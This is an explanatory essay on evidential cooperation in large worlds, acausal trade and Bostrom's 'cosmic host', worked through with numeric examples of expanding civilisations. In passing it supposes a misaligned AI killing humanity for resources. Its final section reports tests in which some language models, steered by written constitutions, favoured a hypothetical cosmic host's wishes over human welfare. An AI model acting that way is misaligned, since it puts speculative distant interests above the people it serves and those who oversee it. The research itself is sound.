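Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this idea to distant civilisations. The universe probably continues far beyond the part we can observe, so it may contain many agents who think about such problems much as expander A does but want different things. If A gives some weight to their goals, this is evidence that they give some weight to A's. The agents don't need to communicate or check what the others did. A may help agents who could never help it, because those who could help A face a similar decision.

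This works only for agents with certain goals. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, assumes "universe-wide values", under which most of what an agent cares about could be beyond its reach. An expander that counts only the paperclips it owns gains nothing when a distant partner makes some. Others must also be able to further the agent's goals. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of mathematicians who care only about new proofs and are so skilled that nobody else could find one they would miss.

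In *acausal trade*, a related idea, two agents each have a model of the other, perhaps because each has worked out the other's source code, and each cooperates only if its model predicts that the other will. This has the same problem of endless mutual simulation as the programs that read each other before choosing. ECL requires no model of any particular partner, only enough similarity for A's choice to be evidence about what others choose.

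Information can therefore undermine ECL. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the game, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You then learn almost nothing new from your own choice, so you defect. If everyone hears similar news, nearly everyone defects and the predictions come true. Civilisations that can never exchange signals at least cannot hear such news directly, although they might still predict one another from theory.

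### Is evidence a reason to act?

Under causal decision theory, the whole argument fails, because A's concession cannot cause anyone beyond A's reach to do anything. A should therefore keep what it has. This view has substantial support among philosophers. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one.

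Its defenders often use medical examples. Suppose 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of everyone else, but a gene causes both the abscesses and a craving for gum. Among people with the gene, chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89%, and among people without it, from 11% to 8%. It would be foolish to refuse gum just because chewing it is evidence that you have the gene.

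Oesterheld replies that the two correlations are different. The gene affects both the craving and the disease, whereas similar agents make similar choices because they reason in similar ways. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with copies. He adds that even an agent who judges actions purely as evidence might chew. If the gene works through a craving, a decision based on studying the statistics is only weak evidence of whether you have the gene.

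The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the theories differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. It also arises in less exotic cases. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) discusses it in relation to problems where many contributions together do good but a single one often makes no difference.

Causal decision theory allows some cooperation between agents who will never meet. If you know that someone will copy you tomorrow, you can cause all the copies to cooperate by committing to it today. Similarly, a government could build cooperation into its colonies before launch, even if they can't contact one another later. But this reasoning gives the government no reason to cooperate with strangers who already exist elsewhere.

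An expander that is unsure which theory is right may still take ECL seriously. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that this kind of evidence matters. By making a concession, A gives up 1 unit of value for certain and gains 50 if the evidence matters. The concession then has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. This calculation assumes that A can measure value under both theories on a single scale.

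### When does a concession pay?

Suppose a concession costs A an amount c, and N similar agents face the same choice. Let ρ be the probability that each concedes if A does, minus the probability that it concedes if A doesn't. If each concession by another agent brings A an average benefit of b, conceding is worthwhile when

N × ρ × b > c

With N = 1, this is Oesterheld's condition for two agents. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, ρ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. Hofstadter's game has 19 other players, so ρ only has to be above 5/38, or about 13%.

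Oesterheld therefore thinks that in a large universe, weak correlations are enough to give A reason to cooperate. If A's cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, A can expect 10 million more of them to do so. This holds even if far more agents ignore the argument and benefit without cooperating. Because the small chances are many and roughly independent, they add up to a large effect that is very likely to occur, so A isn't betting on a tiny chance of a huge reward.

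In a case that passes the test, A can spend one region, worth 1 to it, on someone else's goal. There are a million similar agents and ρ is 1%, so A can expect 10,000 more concessions if it makes its own. The agents have 1,000 different goals among them and each agent helps one goal at random, so about ten of the extra concessions help A's goal. If each of those is worth 0.5 to A, A gains 5 by giving up 1.

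If ρ is 0.1%, A gains only 0.5 and should keep the region. A gains the same if ρ is 1% but the agents have 10,000 goals instead of 1,000. More agents are therefore not always better for A, since they may bring more goals that need help.

There is a more serious complication. Some distant agents share A's goal, and if they concede too, that goal loses the resources they give up. Suppose there are only two goals, with equally many agents pursuing each. Let ρ<sub>same</sub> be A's correlation with agents who share its goal and ρ<sub>other</sub> its correlation with the rest. If both groups are very large, A's own loss is negligible beside everyone else's, and conceding pays only if

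ρ<sub>other</sub> × b > ρ<sub>same</sub> × c

N has dropped out, so a larger universe no longer makes up for a weak correlation with agents who want something else. The ratio of the two correlations determines how much weight A should give to the other goal. At a ratio of 10%, A should concede only if the other goal gains more than ten times what A's own goal loses.

Finnveden discusses this ratio for people with different moral views and guesses that it is at least 10%. He would be surprised if ECL recommended giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) makes the ratio central to a case against ECL. DiGiovanni thinks agents may well correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, ECL would give little practical guidance to humans and early AIs, and probably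 little to superintelligences.

One reply is that the argument for ECL is almost the same whatever an agent wants, so accepting it should be evidence about everyone who considers it. Oesterheld notes that even a group of sadists could use it to secure more opportunities for torture. But an agent's choice is the strongest evidence about the agents most similar to it, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Nobody has measured, even roughly, how the strength of this evidence compares between agents who share its values and agents who don't.

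Human behaviour offers only weak evidence. When Hofstadter ran a version of his game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and some of the six who cooperated did so for unrelated reasons. In later experiments that Oesterheld describes, 97% of players defected after learning that their partner had defected, 84% after learning that their partner had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. We would expect this pattern if people treated their own choice as evidence about their partner's, but psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) supported some of the research on ECL but, according to its *Overview* of the subject, does not currently treat ECL as a priority.

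### Claiming everything, then sharing it

In the example that passed the test, A gave up the use of a region it had already claimed. If A claims all ten regions and uses one for its partners' goals, it cooperates without claiming fewer regions.

Oesterheld argues that agents gain most from cooperation if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. But an agent that adopts such a sum still has the usual instrumental reasons to acquire resources. So evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) seems mostly to change what an expander does with its regions rather than how many it claims, although Oesterheld does not discuss expansion in these terms.

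Cooperation could even lead A to claim more. Suppose an eleventh region is worth 0.05 to A but takes 0.1 to claim, so A would normally leave it alone. If the region is worth 1 to a partner's goal, and A gives that goal a weight of 0.1, the total value is 0.15 and A claims it.

Sharing also requires some resources to be more useful for one partner's goal than for the other's. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, living in separate universes with 100 tons of steel each. If either uses steel for the other's goal, their own goal loses as much as the other's gains, so neither has reason to share. The same is true of two expanders if every region is equally useful for both their goals.

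Now suppose A wants rock and a distant expander, C, wants ice. Region 10 is icy, so it is worth 0.2 to A's goal and 1 to C's. C holds a rocky region that is worth 1 to A's goal and 0.2 to C's. A claims region 10 whatever the ratio of the two correlations is, but it should use the region for C's goal if that ratio is above 0.2 and for its own goal if it is lower.

A partner's goals sometimes give A a reason to take less, for example when a neighbour would use the region instead. Finnveden estimates that about two thirds of the space humanity could reach first would otherwise go to alien civilisations. Someone who cared equally about alien values and our own would be less concerned about losing that two thirds, but would still want humanity to settle the rest.

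Suppose region 6 is worth 1 to A and takes 0.1 to claim, and a neighbour, B, will take it if A doesn't. If ECL leads A to give B's goals half the weight of its own, claiming the region is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, ignoring the resources B would use to claim it, so A still takes it. ECL has a larger effect on racing. In the earlier example of fast and slow travel, A gained 0.3 by speeding up against a slow rival, but the rival lost 0.9. Speeding up is no longer worthwhile for A if it gives the rival's goals more than a third of the weight of its own. So ECL may give A reason not to waste resources competing for space, even if it doesn't give A reason to leave that space to its neighbours.

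These calculations concern neighbours A can reach, but A's reason for caring about them would come from correlations with agents elsewhere. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers both civilisations that a misaligned AI meets and those whose existence it can only infer. He suggests that developers could try to avoid making an AI spiteful or unwilling to compromise. He roughly estimates that ECL makes such work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable.

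Another exception concerns young civilisations. An AI that accepted ECL might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone for its resources. The AI would give up very little by sparing one star in a galaxy of 100 billion. But Finnveden notes that this requires distant agents who care more about preserving such civilisations than about whatever else the AI could do with those resources.

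Some partners might instead value space that nobody has touched. If only A can reach region 10, it can satisfy them by staying away, which is full restraint. If B can also reach it, A may have to claim the region to keep it empty. These cases are inferences from ECL, not results from the literature. They suggest that distant partners make restraint optimal only if those partners care whether A takes a region at all and would get what they want if A left it alone.

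### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

Even agents who want to cooperate may not settle on the same terms. Oesterheld illustrates this with three people who own cakes and cannot communicate. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. In the table, a cake of a person's less preferred flavour is worth 1 to them.

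| Person | Owns at first | Value | Owns after one possible exchange | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| Second | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| Third | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Everyone gains from this exchange, but infinitely many other exchanges would also benefit all three. Choosing the one with the largest total value isn't necessarily fair, because it gives all the strawberry cake to the second person and all the vanilla to the first, leaving the third with nothing. If we measured the second person's enjoyment in units a hundredth the size, she would get every cake, even though her tastes would be the same. Agents therefore need a common way to scale their goals, and distant civilisations might choose different ones.

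*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. The agents face the same problem as in choosing between borders, because they may settle on different compromises. If A and C do so, each gets less help than it hoped for, but they can't go to war because they can never meet.

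Oesterheld adds that many goals are simple sums of what happens in each place. If every goal in a compromise has this form, A can decide how to use its own regions without knowing exactly what anyone else is doing. This doesn't work for every goal. For example, an agent that wants at least one copy of a proof to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second copy, so its partners would have to guess whether somebody else was already working on the proof.

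### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether such cooperation could produce something like a moral order for the whole of existence. He defines the *cosmic host* as the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations that control galaxies, superintelligent AIs, beings running our universe as a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways for one to exist. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

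The host's members might share *cosmic norms*, which are rules or expectations that most of them follow. These could develop because members are in contact, because advanced civilisations come to want similar things, or because members predict one another's choices. The host could also influence places it cannot reach. If it predicts that an expander will follow the norms, it could reward the expander by advancing the expander's goals in regions the host controls. This is closer to acausal trade than to ECL because it relies on predicting how the expander will behave.

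Suppose a host would spend three of its regions on A's goal if it predicted that A would spend one of A's ten regions on the host's goal. Let q be the probability that such a host exists and predicts A correctly. By complying, A gives up one region and gains 3q regions on average, so it does better to comply when q is above one third. A can comply without hearing from the host, but only if it knows what the host wants.

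Bostrom's description of a good "cosmic citizen" mainly concerns how a civilisation uses resources. Under the norms, each civilisation might be free to use part of what it controls for its own purposes but be expected to cooperate and respect others' interests. An expander could claim everything within reach and still behave this way. The norms might also limit how much a civilisation could claim, but Bostrom does not say they would.

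Some possible norms would encourage expansion. Bostrom lists several ways the host could share out influence over the rules, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy. With one vote per joule, but not one vote per civilisation, A would gain influence by taking a tenth region, so an expander that wanted more say over the norms would have another reason to acquire resources.

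Bostrom also thinks the host may prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. He suggests that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An agent with those preferences could give up most of the galaxies it had claimed and lose little of what it values. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two options and harder to bargain with.

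One objection is that nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom accepts that our knowledge of them is often lacking, but expects a superintelligence to be better at working them out. Until then, he suggests, we could keep open the option of using resources as the norms require. For an expander, this might mean claiming a star but leaving its fuel unburned. But even a superintelligence may be unable to work out the norms if they depend on facts about places that nobody here can observe. A might imagine one host that rewards sharing and another, equally likely, that rewards the opposite. If the rewards are the same size, they cancel out and A has no reason to change its plans.

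In 2026, a researcher who examined the proposal found that it depends on five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a recognisable sense, some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about distant places. Those preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. The first is doubtful, since an alien species could survive well in its own environment without reasoning about cooperation as humans do. If a few civilisations were far stronger than the rest, their demands might be closer to domination than to norms.

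The same researcher ran early tests of whether language models would defer to cosmic norms. Models assigned different philosophies proposed changes to a set of principles for AI behaviour. Another model merged the proposals into two "constitutions", one assuming a 10% chance that a cosmic host and its norms existed and the other a 90% chance. Several models then answered 30 moral dilemmas under each constitution, with possible answers that favoured human welfare, less suffering or the host's wishes.

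Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence and sided with the host more often under the 90% constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally preferred to reduce suffering, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. The constitution that seemed to change behaviour most relied explicitly on ECL. Language models also wrote the dilemmas, drawing on the kinds of stories that were probably common in their training data. The tests measure how far written instructions can change a model's answers, not whether an AI would arrive at such norms by itself or give up any resources because of them.
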